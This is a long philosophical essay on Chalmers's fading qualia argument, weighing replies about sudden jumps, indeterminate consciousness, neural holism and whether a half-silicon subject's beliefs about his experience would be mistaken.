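When H is near 0.71, the squared term almost vanishes and H falls at a rate of only about 0.71ε. On the illustrative scale, replacing one neuron out of 10<sup>11</sup> makes ε equal to 5 × 10⁻¹². In a subject who has just crossed the threshold, H then stays at almost exactly 0.71 for about 700,000 units of the equation's time, and later falls from 0.6 to 0.1 in about 15 units. If a unit is a millisecond, the plateau lasts about twelve minutes and the fall about 15 milliseconds. If a unit is a second, the plateau lasts about eight days and the fall about 15 seconds. Replacing more neurons during the plateau shortens it.

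So a subject like Joe does reappear, for about 15 units of time. How much that matters depends on how long a unit is. If his experience vanishes in a hundredth of a second, he hardly has time to form a judgement about the faded stage, and it isn't clear that he is wrong about anything while he is still conscious. But if he spends several seconds at around 0.3, praising the bright uniforms throughout, he is as much of a problem for Chalmers's opponent as the original Joe, because the coherence premise covers every rational subject, including those who exist only briefly.

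The model can't remove intermediate cases from the row of separate systems either. If several systems start at the same vividness with slightly different values of L, then H an hour later is a continuous function of L, as it is for any equation of this kind after a finite time. So if surgeons can vary L finely enough by replacing parts of neurons, H will be 0.4 in some system at the end of the hour. Only the value that H approaches as time goes to infinity depends discontinuously on L. The model therefore doesn't refute Chalmers's footnote, at least for what subjects experience at a given moment. Taken literally, the equation never even produces a subject with no experience, because H shrinks by a roughly constant proportion per unit of time as it gets small, and so never reaches 0.

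Mogensen also notes that the abrupt change at the threshold is in which values of H are stable. Chalmers's claim is that one magnitude depends continuously on another, and Mogensen says stability is arguably not a magnitude. Someone might try to repair the model by saying that a person is conscious only while some variable is at a stable resting point. Mogensen answers that the variable can't be H, because anyone whose experience has a vividness above zero is having an experience, whether or not that value is stable. He doesn't see what other variable it could be.

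He also complains that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think vividness obeys such an equation, and say only that we should not assume otherwise. This is a little unfair if they mean the equation only to illustrate how gradual reasoning can go wrong. But the mathematical possibility of a collapse does little to make it plausible that replacing neurons would cause one.

### What a jump would cost

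On the collapse model, Joe exists only briefly, but he still appears in the series of replacements. Avoiding Joe entirely therefore requires a true discontinuity in the law or some other way for the loss to be sudden. Mogensen defends a sudden loss by comparing experience to handwriting that gets fainter while its content stays the same. He also argues that there may be no fact about whether some systems are conscious.

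The law connecting physical systems to experience could also be probabilistic. A radioactive atom decays all at once, although its chance of having decayed rises smoothly with time. Similarly, the chance that a system has experience might fall smoothly as chips replace neurons, so that a half-replaced system has an even chance of full vivid experience and an even chance of none. Such a law contains no discontinuity and allows no faded subjects. But it would make physically identical subjects differ in whether they are conscious, with nothing to explain the difference. If chance settles whether a system has experience only once, something has to store the result. If it does so at every moment, the experience of partly replaced subjects would switch on and off.

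Accepting a plain jump lets Chalmers's opponent keep the coherence premise. Every conscious subject in the row has vivid experience and is right about it, and the systems after the cut-off are wrong only in the way that Robot is wrong. Chalmers thinks this kind of error may be tolerable, since in a system without experience there is in a sense nobody to be mistaken. The opponent accepted Robot at the start, so she takes on no new commitment.

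Anyone who holds that experience could vanish at a single replacement must accept a law unlike any other that we know, with a boundary that nothing explains. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives some indication of how few people want to accept such a law. It sets out sudden loss, fading and persistence as the three options, and argues that Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who defend integrated information theory, are committed to gradual fading. On that theory consciousness depends on a quantity that comes in degrees, so its supporters would naturally expect fading.

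It is difficult to say whether a jump is harder to accept than Joe, because the objections to both rest on extrapolation. The case against jumps extends a pattern in the known fundamental laws, none of which connects matter with experience, to a law that would connect them. Joe is implausible if a pattern in people with ordinary brains extends to a subject with half of one. The first pattern seems firmer, because Chalmers knows of no exception to it among fundamental laws. The second has apparent exceptions in people who are blind and deny it, since they are wrong about their own experience, and he has to set them aside as not fully rational. An opponent would therefore probably do better to accept Joe, but she would then have to explain how someone could be so wrong about what he is experiencing while nothing in his thinking has gone wrong.

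## Could it be indeterminate whether the subject is conscious?

Mogensen denies that there is a fact at every point in the row about how much experience the system has, which both a sudden and a gradual loss would require. On his account, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original subject's vivid experience of the basketball game or no experience at all, but determinate that he has no other experience, such as a murky view of the game. If this is coherent, an opponent of organizational invariance can keep the coherence premise, because the row contains no conscious subject who is badly wrong about his experience. Mogensen must assume that experience can have borderline cases and that the brain activity behind an experience forms a whole on which its parts depend.

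### A pattern that stops being brain activity

Mogensen suggests that people who hold a biological theory of consciousness could reply with an analogy to water. Water is the liquid form of H<sub>2</sub>O, so another liquid that was just as clear and drinkable would not be water. On a biological theory, experience is likewise a certain organization *of neural tissue*, so the same organization in silicon would not be experience.

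Mogensen also cites neuroscientific evidence suggesting that when people consciously perceive a scene, widely separated groups of neurons synchronize their activity and together encode one coherent representation of it. (He takes this description from Stanislas Dehaene, though Dehaene sees no reason why a simulation of this architecture would not be conscious.) A biological theorist can then identify the original subject's experience of the game with one such brain-wide pattern, N, and any different experience with a different pattern.

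Every system in the row is a functional isomorph of the first, so the overall pattern of activity stays the same and only its material changes. An experience of pale pink would need a different pattern, which never occurs. The remaining question about Joe is whether his pattern still counts as *brain* activity. The word "brain" has no exact boundary, so there may be no answer for a system halfway along the row. In that case it is also indeterminate whether N is present, and whether Joe has the experience that is identical to N.

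Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle in the Lyceum. Admirers replace the bronze with gold one tiny piece at a time, keeping the exact shape, until no bronze is left. At some point it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze on the pedestal, and therefore whether there is a bronze of Aristotle. But there is definitely no bronze of any other philosopher, and the statue never becomes a blurred bronze of Aristotle, which would correspond to Joe's murky colours.

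The comparison won't persuade a dualist like Chalmers, for whom experience is a further feature that natural laws connect to the physical world. Such a law would presumably either give a half-silicon system an experience or not, however people use the word "brain". Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, argues that property dualists who think vagueness belongs to language must hold that it is never vague whether something is conscious. Michael Ryan Perkins argues in his dissertation that strong versions of dualism leave no room for borderline consciousness. So among people who think only neurons produce experience, physicalists can use Mogensen's reply but dualists probably can't. The reply still matters, because Chalmers wanted an argument that did not depend on his dualism.

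### Five systems and four boundaries

Whether the reply escapes Chalmers's dilemma depends on how vague words work. Mogensen begins with theories that allow *truth-value gaps*, on which "this is a heap" can be neither true nor false of a borderline heap. One of them is *supervaluationism*, on which a sentence's truth depends on the permissible sharpenings of its vague words. These are the ways of making the words exact that respect how people use them. A sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. Some supervaluationists also hold that a sentence has a higher *degree* of truth the more sharpenings make it true.

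Here is an invented series of five systems. Suppose "brain" has four permissible sharpenings, which require at least 80, 60, 40 or 20 per cent of the neurons to be living. The middle columns show whether each system has N, and so the vivid experience, under each sharpening.

| System | Living neurons | 80% rule | 60% rule | 40% rule | 20% rule | "It has the vivid experience" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
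| 1 | 100% | yes | yes | yes | yes | true |
| 2 | 75% | no | yes | yes | yes | neither (degree 3/4) |
| 3 | 50% | no | no | yes | yes | neither (degree 1/2) |
| 4 | 25% | no | no | no | yes | neither (degree 1/4) |
| 5 | 0% | no | no | no | no | false |

The degree of truth falls a little at each step, so in one sense experience disappears gradually. But "system 3 has a faded experience" is false on all four sharpenings, because on each one the system has either the vivid experience or none.

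The claim that system 2 has the vivid experience and system 3 does not is true only under the 60 per cent rule, so it is not true. The same holds for the other three pairs, each with a different rule. No one can truly say of any particular replacement that it caused a sudden loss, taking a subject from vivid experience to none.

But the sentence "*some* replacement takes a subject from vivid experience to none" is true under all four rules, so a supervaluationist must count it as true. On this view there is a last conscious system, but it isn't true of any particular system that it is the last. Mogensen concedes this in a footnote. Strictly speaking, then, a supervaluationist accepts the fade-or-jump premise and rejects the no-jump premise.

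Other theories of degrees give a different result. Suppose that "A and B" gets the lower of the degrees of A and B, and that "some step is like this" gets the highest degree that any single step gets. Then "the step from system 2 to system 3 removes the vivid experience" has degree 1/2, the lower of 3/4 and 1/2. No step has a higher degree, so "some step removes the vivid experience" also has degree 1/2. A longer row with smaller steps would give about the same figure. The no-jump premise is therefore only half true. So is the fade-or-jump premise, since "some subject has faded experience" has degree 0.

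The supervaluationist's jump is much less troubling than the one Chalmers rejected. Supervaluationism also implies that some number of grains makes a heap while one fewer does not, and no one concludes that nature has a discontinuity there. Chalmers objected to discontinuities in the laws. If experience is brain activity, the physical facts change evenly along the row, and the boundary depends only on how we decide to use the word "brain". It is still hard to believe that whether someone feels a headache could be unsettled in the way that whether something is a heap can be.

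Joe, as system 3, still insists that he is seeing bright red. Under the 40 and 20 per cent rules, he has the original subject's experience and is right about all of it. Under the other two rules, he has no experience and makes the same mistake as Robot. None of the four rules makes him a conscious subject who is massively wrong, so he is not a counterexample to the coherence premise. His only new mistake is claiming that he is *definitely* conscious.

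Mogensen isn't worried by this mistake. Anyone who allows absent qualia already accepts Robot, who is definitely unconscious and claims the opposite. Chalmers also presents the coherence premise as an empirical regularity, and there are no uncontroversial cases of indeterminate consciousness that could support extending it to Joe. This is a good answer to Chalmers's argument as he states it. But Joe isn't the only one who makes the mistake. System 2 is still three-quarters living tissue, and its thought "I am certainly feeling something" isn't true. Someone who finds that incredible should probably find Robot incredible too, which gives her a reason to reject absent qualia that doesn't depend on the row.

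### Replacing the visual neurons first

The order of replacement starts to matter when chips replace the visual neurons first. If Joe then lost his sight but kept his hearing, he would be definitely conscious and would sincerely describe bright uniforms while seeing nothing, so Chalmers's argument would apply to him. Mogensen therefore has to deny that Joe loses only his vision.

He does so with a principle he calls *neural holism*. According to this principle, the parts of the brain-wide pattern that encode particular experiences, such as the roar of the crowd, produce those experiences only as parts of an overarching pattern of brain activity that integrates information from many groups of neurons. So if the whole assembly of cells and chips still counts as a brain, Joe has the entire original experience, including sight. If it doesn't, he has none of it. If it is indeterminate whether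 the assembly counts as a brain, it is also indeterminate whether Joe hears the crowd and whether he sees the uniforms.

People who lose their sight through damage to the visual cortex seem to be counterexamples to this, because they can still hear. Mogensen answers that their remaining neurons belong to a brain-wide pattern that lacks visual information but consists entirely of brain activity. Joe's auditory neurons belong to a pattern that still includes visual information, but much of that pattern is silicon.

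Combining these two cases produces a harder one. A woman with damage to her visual cortex hears normally and is definitely conscious. Surgeons then implant chips that do exactly what her lost neurons did, and she says she can see again. She is now in Joe's position. If the chips make up a small enough share of the whole system, neural holism implies that she does see, even though chips do her visual processing. If they make up enough of it that it is indeterminate whether the system counts as a brain, the operation has also made it indeterminate whether she hears anything, even though the surgeons did not touch the neurons she hears with.

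The first result is odd but coherent. A bronze with a gold nose is still a bronze of a man with a nose. The second is at least as hard to believe as Chalmers's original case of Joe. Mogensen could avoid it if replacing the visual neurons never made it indeterminate whether "brain" applies, but a surgeon could then replace the neurons for smell and touch, leaving only those for hearing alive.

In his 2024 working paper, Mogensen called the need for this assumption the greatest weakness of his reply. He supports the assumption with *phenomenal holism*. A person's *total phenomenal state* is her overall experience at a given moment, which includes everything she is experiencing. Phenomenal holism is the view that each part of this experience is conscious only because it belongs to some total state. He compares a part to a sound wave, which can pass from air into water but is always just a disturbance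 in whichever medium it is in. Similarly, a pain can persist while the rest of a person's experience changes, but at every moment it depends on some total state.

To get from phenomenal holism to neural holism, Mogensen adds two identities that he thinks a biological theorist would naturally accept:

- A total phenomenal state is an overarching pattern of brain activity.
- The parts of that state are the parts of the pattern that encode different aspects of its content.

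If a part of the experience is conscious only as part of a total state, the matching part of the pattern is conscious only as part of a larger pattern of brain activity.

The main argument for phenomenal holism is that it explains the unity of consciousness. There is something it is like to have the roar, the colours and the headache all at once, so they are not three separate experiences that happen to occur together. Chalmers accepts phenomenal holism, with some caveats, and developed this argument for it with Tim Bayne. Mogensen concludes that Chalmers cannot use the fading qualia argument against biological theories.

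The derivation has a gap, though. Phenomenal holism implies that Joe's hearing must belong to some whole, but it does not determine which one. After the visual neurons have gone, the remaining neurons still exchange signals and jointly encode the sounds, the smells and the headache, so they seem to form an overarching pattern of their own, made entirely of living tissue. To exclude this pattern, Mogensen needs the further claim that a pattern does not produce its own total state while it is part of a larger integrated one. This claim has some plausibility, since we don't normally count the torso of a statue as a second statue. But holism about experience does not obviously imply it, and Chalmers could accept holism without this claim.

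Rejecting holism altogether doesn't necessarily rescue Chalmers's argument. Some reject it because they think local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, and Mogensen argues that such local theories also cast doubt on people's ability to report their experiences accurately. Block, the best-known defender of a biological theory, favours a local theory. He can't use Mogensen's reply, but he doesn't need it, since he rejects the coherence premise. There may be a position between holism and local theories, as Geoffrey Lee has argued against holism without relying on local theories. Mogensen believes, however, that his own version of holism is weak enough to escape Lee's objections.

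### Can experience have borderline cases?

Many philosophers, including Chalmers, have the intuition that it can't be indeterminate whether something is conscious. Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares consciousness to a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if it gives off any light at all. On this view, a sleepy or confused person is not a borderline case, because she is definitely having a sleepy or confused experience.

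Simon supports the intuition with an argument about vague words. He claims that every borderline case has a description that *shows* a competent speaker why it is borderline. For example, a man who is 5 feet 10 inches tall is a borderline case of "tall" among European men, and anyone who has mastered the word can see why from his height. Simon then assumes that *zombies*, creatures physically like us but without experience, are conceivable. If they are, no physical description of a thing rules out that it is definitely unconscious, so no physical description can show that it is a borderline case of "conscious". Simon applies this to a series of brains whose neurons are further and further apart, but it applies equally to Joe. The description "half of his neurons are chips" may show that he is a borderline case of "has a brain", but not that he is a borderline case of "conscious".

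In Simon's view, descriptions of experience also fail to show that consciousness can be indeterminate. Someone listening to quieter and quieter tones may become unsure whether she heard anything, but there could still be an exact moment at which the experience stopped.

Mogensen's best response is probably to press the comparison with water. Simon accepts that if "water" names the substance that actually fills our lakes, a mixture of three parts water and one part lookalike can be a borderline case, even though no one can see the difference. He thinks "conscious" is different because the rules for using it hardly connect it to physical descriptions. A biological theorist can reply that science discovers this connection, which can settle which cases are borderline even if speakers can't see it. Simon also limits his conclusion to *vagueness*, and leaves open that "conscious" could be indeterminate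 in some other way. Mogensen needs "Joe has the experience" to be neither true nor false, whether or not the reason is vagueness. He also needs the link between the experience and N to hold definitely for every system in the row, including the ones in the middle, and a critic could reasonably doubt that.

Michael Antony had reached the same conclusion as Simon earlier, in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague* (2008). He set out four necessary conditions for conceiving of a borderline case of anything and argued that "conscious state" can't meet all of them. Simon thinks Antony's argument is open to serious objections.

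The opposing case rests on how gradual nature is. In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) sets out four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems, or some cases are indeterminate. He rejects the first two as highly counterintuitive and argues that they may not even avoid the choice between the other two. A sharp line is hard to reconcile with most scientific theories, which explain consciousness by something that comes in degrees. If a mental state is conscious when enough of the brain has access to it, for example, nothing in the theory determines exactly how much is enough. Mogensen adds that evolution led from single-celled organisms to humans through countless small changes, which makes a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious life hard to believe.

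The usual objection to borderline cases of consciousness is that we cannot imagine what one would be like. Schwitzgebel replied in *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021) that the demand to imagine one is paradoxical, because imagining what a state is like means imagining a definite experience.

According to a reviewer of Michael Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021), Tye argues that we can't conceive of borderline cases of consciousness, and that the best explanation is that there aren't any. Because he also finds no plausible place for a sharp line, he concludes that even the basic particles of physics have a simple form of consciousness. On his view, larger things inherit it only when they have internal representations that are ready to guide action. The reviewer objects that it can be vague whether a representation is ready to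 guide action, so it can still be vague whether a larger thing is conscious. He adds that people once thought life had no borderline cases because it required a vital force, which a thing either had or lacked, but biologists now accept viruses as borderline cases.

The inconceivability of borderline cases seems weak evidence against them, at least for a physicalist. But evolution and the graded theories support borderline cases among systems that differ in *organization*, such as jellyfish and humans. Chalmers could accept all of these cases and still deny that Joe is borderline, because Joe has exactly the organization of a conscious human. Anyone who counts Joe as borderline must already think that a system's material matters to whether it is conscious. Mogensen's reply can therefore defend a biological theory against the fading qualia argument, but it gives no reason to adopt the theory.

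### If the boundary is sharp after all

*Epistemicists* think that every vague word has an exact boundary that we can't discover. On their view, only one of the rules in the table is correct, and some single replacement takes a subject from vivid experience to none. Mogensen argues that even this isn't absurd.

He asks us to imagine writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" in pencil repeatedly, pressing more lightly each time, until no sentence is left on the page. The writing gets fainter, but the last legible sentence describes the socks as just as bright as the first one did. The marks on the page are the *vehicle* of the description, and the bright yellow socks are part of its *content*. A vehicle can degrade gradually while its content stays the same, until there is no vehicle left to have any content.

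Mogensen suggests that Joe's experience works in this way. As chips replace neurons, the vehicle degrades but continues to represent bright uniforms and a roaring crowd. When people try to attend to an experience of blue, they mostly attend to the blue thing, and rarely if ever to the experience itself. Joe therefore has no easy way to notice a change in the vehicle, and he is right about the content.

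The analogy explains how all of the content could disappear at one small step without first becoming dim. It is less clear that it explains how the *feeling* of the experience could disappear that way. A page feels nothing when it loses a sentence, whereas the subject goes from a splitting headache to nothing. If the felt quality of an experience is simply its content, as some philosophers hold, then the analogy covers it. If not, a degraded experience may feel different even though its content is the same. Mogensen replies that Joe's failure to notice such a difference would hardly be baffling. That may be true, but it means accepting that a rational subject can be wrong about how his experience feels, and an opponent of the fading qualia argument who accepts enough error of this kind no longer needs the handwriting analogy.

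Supervaluationists can also use the analogy, since they too have to say that some replacement removes the vivid experience. But Perkins argues that supervaluationism conflicts with the view that the character of an experience is what it represents, so supervaluationists who hold that view may have trouble using the analogy.

Nick Bostrom's proposal that Joe has the same quality of experience in a smaller *quantity* is different from Mogensen's degrees of truth. Two people in pain have more pain between them than one, but "someone is in pain" is no truer of two people than of one. On Bostrom's view, Joe definitely has the original subject's headache, only in a smaller quantity, whereas on Mogensen's main view it is neither true nor false that Joe has a headache.

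Mogensen objected that Bostrom's proposal ends in a jump unless Robot is conscious, and Bostrom does not defend jumps. But Bostrom could use the analogy of fading handwriting. The quantity of experience would fall smoothly, like the pressure on the pencil, while the colours stayed bright until one last replacement removed them all.

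## What the half-replaced subject believes about his experience

Mogensen and Bostrom try to avoid the conclusion that Joe is massively mistaken by changing what is true of his experience. An opponent can instead accept that his experience has faded and reject the same-judgement premise, so that his beliefs about it differ from the original's. Both sides agree that Joe says what the original says, since he is a functional isomorph, but people can say things they don't believe.

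### Searle's trapped patient

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle describes a patient who is slowly going blind because his brain is deteriorating. Doctors put silicon chips into his visual cortex, and his sight returns. As the deterioration continues, they add more chips until they have replaced his whole brain. Searle imagines three outcomes. The patient's mental life might go on exactly as before. It might go on while he becomes paralysed and hears the doctors pronounce him brain dead. Or his experience might shrink to nothing while his behaviour stays the same.

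In the last case, the doctors hold up a red object and ask the patient what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going totally blind, but he hears his own voice, which he can't control, reporting a red object. This patient knows that his experience has faded. If Joe is like him, Joe can't say what he is experiencing but isn't mistaken about it, so he is not a counterexample to the coherence premise.

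Searle wanted to show that a mind can exist without the usual behaviour and the behaviour without a mind. For that, it is enough that we can imagine each outcome from the patient's point of view. He called it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons, so he wasn't predicting what would happen to a real patient. Chalmers's argument is about what the actual laws of nature allow, and he thinks they rule out the trapped patient.

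### No room for the new belief

Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could support his despair. To think "I can't see anything" and to be amazed by it, the patient needs mental states that the original subject lacks. His remaining neurons can't supply them, because they receive the same signals and fire in the same way as the corresponding neurons in the original subject, which help to support the thought that this is a nice basketball game. Searle is surely not suggesting that the silicon chips support the new beliefs. The only possibility left is that they arise from an interaction between neurons and chips that never affects the processing, and Chalmers calls such an interaction magical.

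He can also just about imagine that swapping neurons for silicon might turn a few experiences from red to blue, but going from enjoying the game to "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" is a far larger change. If beliefs could change that much while the brain's organization stayed the same, and still depended on the physical brain at all, they would have to follow a rule that assigns delight to that organization in neurons and dismay to it in silicon.

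This is a good reply if Searle's patient is a functional isomorph, but Searle's description doesn't make him one. To explain how the case is possible, Searle supposes that the regions that produce consciousness gradually decay while the chips duplicate the input-output functions of the *whole* central nervous system. Chips could do that without copying the brain neuron by neuron. They could control the patient's voice and limbs by themselves, while the surviving tissue, now cut off from his muscles, did something different from what it used to do. That tissue could then produce his despair. Such a patient may well be possible, but he isn't a counterexample to organizational invariance, because he lacks the original's organization at the level of neurons, which is the level Chalmers works with.

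### What the reply assumes about belief

Chalmers needs a link between belief and functional organization, and the strongest candidate is a functional account of belief. On this account, to believe that it is raining is to be in a state that seeing rain tends to cause, and that tends to make a person who wants to stay dry pick up an umbrella. Joe has every such state that the original subject has, so he has all the same beliefs.

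Chalmers also offers a weaker assumption, that even if belief depends on more than functioning, a person's beliefs can't change from one elaborate set to a very different one while his functioning stays exactly the same. He thinks only "a dualist of a very strong variety" would deny this.

The weaker assumption rules out new beliefs, but it less clearly rules out the *loss* of old ones. Chalmers's opponent already holds that silicon with the right organization can fail to produce experience, and could easily say the same of belief. As silicon replaces Joe's neurons, his belief that he sees bright red would then become less and less of a belief, and no horrified thought would take its place. The rule connecting matter with belief would no longer seem so arbitrary, because silicon would simply produce neither experience nor belief.

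*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) retells the story with a subject called Mary, and argues that if her judgements eroded along with her visual experience, they would become radically disconnected from the functional organization of her brain. That is true, but someone who believes that experience can be disconnected from functional organization may be willing to say the same of judgement. According to a footnote, a reviewer reasonably asked for more reasons to think that the subject's cognitive states stay fixed.

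The same-judgement premise does allow Joe to *learn* that his experience has faded. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* imagines that the person undergoing replacement is himself an advocate of integrated information theory, which implies that his consciousness is fading. He could doubt what he has found out about himself, or he could trust the theory and conclude, correctly if the theory is true, that his experience has faded. But an intact person who received the same information would reason in the same way and falsely reach the same conclusion. Joe's belief would be true, but his faded experience would have played no part in forming it.

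### If thinking depends on experience

Philosophers call a mental state *intentional* if it is about something, as the belief that Paris is in France is about Paris. Horgan and Tienson (2002) say that recent philosophy of mind commonly treats intentionality and experience as independent. On this view, pains and itches have a feel but aren't about anything, and what a belief is about doesn't depend on any feel. The same-judgement premise is most natural on this view, since Joe's experience can then fade without affecting what he thinks.

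Horgan and Tienson reject the picture. As *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* quotes them, they hold that a kind of intentionality found throughout human mental life is "constitutively determined by phenomenology alone". On their view, a thought has its content *by virtue of* what it is like to have it, not merely because a law of nature ties that content to an experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* describes a general theory of this kind, on which every intentional state is either an experience or importantly related to one, and names Searle's work among its influences. Searle argues that we understand unconscious mental states only in terms derived from conscious ones. He also separates real intentionality, such as a man's thirst, from the "as-if" kind, such as the thirst we attribute to an unwatered lawn.

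On a view like this, Robot has beliefs about the basketball game only in a metaphorical sense, as when we say that a lawn is thirsty. Joe is somewhere between Robot and a person, and how wrong he is about his experience depends on which neurons the surgeons have replaced.

Suppose the chips are spread evenly through Joe's brain. His experience of thinking "those uniforms are bright" has then faded along with his experience of the colours, and the thought has lost some of what made it a thought. He doesn't fully believe it, so he isn't fully mistaken.

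But suppose instead that the surgeons began with vision and have left alone the neurons that underlie conscious thinking. If thinking that one sees bright red has a feel of its own, separate from the feel of seeing it, Joe still has that feel in full, and the complete belief along with it. He thinks, clearly and consciously, that the uniforms are vivid, while they look pale to him. Chalmers needs only one such subject. The opponent could avoid this case by claiming that thoughts about colour experience get their content from the colour experience itself, so that when the red fades, the thought about it changes too. (She could also appeal to Mogensen's neural holism, on which the colours wouldn't fade separately, but then she already has a way out.)

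Philosophers dispute whether experience determines what people think. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that this would require experience and content to vary together in a way that Horgan, Tienson and their frequent co-author George Graham have not established. Bailey and Richards find inadequate reason to think that experience determines even perceptual beliefs, such as the belief that there is a tomato on the table, and some reason to doubt that it determines anything else. Joe's beliefs about his own experience are presumably not perceptual, so there is some reason to doubt that his experience determines them.

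### Beliefs that contain the experience

Chalmers holds that some thoughts about experience get their content from the experience. He sketched the idea in *The Conscious Mind*, which also restates the fading qualia argument, and worked it out in detail in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (2003).

Suppose a woman attends to the way a tomato looks and thinks that seeing it is like *this*. On Chalmers's account, she has formed a *direct phenomenal concept*, whose content includes the quality of her experience. He compares it to a slot, and whatever quality fills the slot is what the concept is about. If she applies the concept to the experience she took it from, her belief can't be false. Chalmers says this follows almost by definition, but he denies that the belief is trivial, because it excludes many possibilities, such as her having the kind of experience that grass usually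 gives her.

Two people can therefore be functionally identical and still have different beliefs. Chalmers's example uses Frank Jackson's Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has only ever seen black, white and grey. Inverted Mary is her physical and functional twin, except that red things give her the experience that green things would give Mary. When the two women first see a tomato, they learn different things about what it is like to see one.

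Chalmers claims only that these twins are coherently conceivable, and if organizational invariance is true, the laws of nature don't allow them. But the fading qualia argument tries to refute the supposition that the laws do allow functional twins with different experiences. If they do, Chalmers's account implies that such twins can have different beliefs about their experiences. When Joe attends to the uniforms and thinks "I am having *this*", he has a true belief about pale pink, while the original subject has a true belief about bright red. So on Chalmers's own account, the same-judgement premise is false as it stands.

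A footnote to a post on the philosophy blog Vacchablogga points out this difficulty and offers a repair. If experience helps to constitute judgements, then function fixes every judgement about experience only if it also fixes experience, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. But the argument could rely on the weaker premise that function fixes a person's judgements about whether his experience has *changed*. A half-replaced patient will then wrongly judge that it hasn't.

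### Brightness, detail and sameness with before

Chalmers holds that most beliefs about experience are not direct. Beliefs such as "I am having a red experience" and "I am in pain" normally apply concepts the person already had, and they can be false. For example, someone who expects to be burnt may briefly mistake a cold sensation for a hot one. Joe's errors must therefore be in beliefs that are not direct, and some of these errors are harder to explain away than others.

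Joe's belief that he is having a "red" experience is fairly easy to explain away. Chalmers distinguishes two meanings of "red." If the word means the quality that red things typically cause in normal members of the community, Joe is wrong. If it means the quality that red things typically cause in *him*, and he has always been half silicon, then that quality is pale pink and he is right.

Whether he is right that the uniforms are bright depends on what he is comparing them with. If all his colours have faded in proportion, the uniforms are still among the brightest things he sees. They are dim only compared with what other people see or what he used to see.

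The comparison with Joe's own past works only if his past experience was different. In the row of separate systems that Chalmers describes, Joe might have been half silicon since birth, and then his belief that the uniforms look as bright as they always have would be true. Vacchablogga's repair therefore works only for a single patient who undergoes the surgery, and, unlike the original argument, it requires that he remain the same person. Such a patient is mistaken even if his memory of bright red has faded to match the pink he now sees, because his belief that the uniforms looked like this last year is about the experience he had then.

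Beliefs about detail are the ones that nothing I can find in these accounts explains away.

Suppose the original subject attends to two slightly different reds and thinks that *this* shade differs from *that* one. Joe does the same, but the two shades have merged in his experience, so his belief is false. Chalmers discusses the opposite mistake, in which a subject takes two different qualities to be the same. He counts the direct belief about each quality as true and the belief that they are identical as false, because an identity between two direct concepts can be false. Joe's mistake fits the same pattern. His history makes no difference, since someone who had been half silicon since birth would make the same mistake. The words "same" and "different" don't get their meaning here from any outside object, so there is no other sense in which he is right.

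The amount of error can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose the original subject sees a line of a thousand shades running from one colour to another and correctly judges that any two of them look different. In Joe's experience, neighbouring shades have merged into groups of equal size.

| Shades left in Joe's experience | False judgements, among all pairs of shades | False judgements, among neighbouring shades |
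| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 90% |
| 10 | 9.9% | 99% |
| 2 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

If Joe has half the shades left, he is wrong about half the fine distinctions but almost never wrong when two shades are far apart. Even with ten shades left, he is right about nine pairs in ten. Chalmers could choose a subject further along the series, who sees only one or two shades and insists that he sees a thousand. That subject is badly wrong by any measure, but he also has very little visual experience left, and Chalmers's case is strongest when the subject is plainly conscious. Chalmers could answer that the subject's hearing and headache may still be vivid, as long as the chips have so far affected only his vision.

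### If experience acts on the brain

An *interactionist* holds that experience is something beyond the physical workings of the brain and that it acts on them, so a headache itself helps to make a man groan. If this is right, surgeons who removed the headache would also change how the neurons fire, and they might not be able to build the series.

In *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia*, Brownstein (2025) defends a view of this kind using the de Broglie-Bohm interpretation of quantum mechanics. On that interpretation, particles always have definite positions, and a wavefunction with many branches guides them. Brownstein proposes that experience influences which branch the particles follow, and so which neurons fire.

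Brownstein imagines a chip that takes over the brain region for colour perception and leaves the patient without colour experience. If someone shows the patient a red object and a green one and asks which is green, he senses the right answer, but only as a gut feeling. Brownstein argues that people know whether they are deciding from a gut feeling or from something they consciously see, so this patient would behave differently from someone with an intact brain. But the chip was supposed to preserve the brain's function. Brownstein takes this contradiction as evidence that experience has effects.

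The weak step is the claim that the patient would behave differently. By assumption, the chip sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals the living region would have sent, so he will say that he plainly sees which object is green. He could say anything else only if experience were already acting on his brain, which is what Brownstein is trying to show. Brownstein also accepts that his proposal means modifying the Born rule, which physicists use to calculate the probabilities of measurement results. This is a serious drawback, given how well the rule has stood up to experiment.

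If interactionism is true, a chip that does only what a neuron's physical parts do leaves out one of the causes of the patient's functioning, which then comes to differ from the original's. The series premise fails, but Robot is also not an isomorph, so organizational invariance does not apply to him, just as it does not apply to Searle's paralysed patient. This objection blocks the argument but does not provide a counterexample to its conclusion.

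To get an unconscious isomorph, she needs a device that affects the neurons exactly as the missing experience would have. If the laws of nature allow such a device for a whole brain, they presumably allow it for half of one, which makes Joe possible again. She can at least explain why he is wrong. The original subject judges that he sees bright red partly because he does see it, whereas Joe's judgement comes from a device that would produce it whatever he saw. Whether a person with such a device in his head still counts as unimpaired is a question about the rationality premise.

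### How much error Joe is left with

The table compares the views on three beliefs Joe might express, assuming he recently had the surgery and his colours have faded and merged.

| What Joe's beliefs depend on | "I am having *this*" | "These two reds look different" | "Nothing has changed" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function alone | false | false | false |
| Function, except that direct concepts take their content from experience (Chalmers 2003) | true | false | false |
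| Experience throughout, with chips spread evenly | less than a full belief | less than a full belief | less than a full belief |

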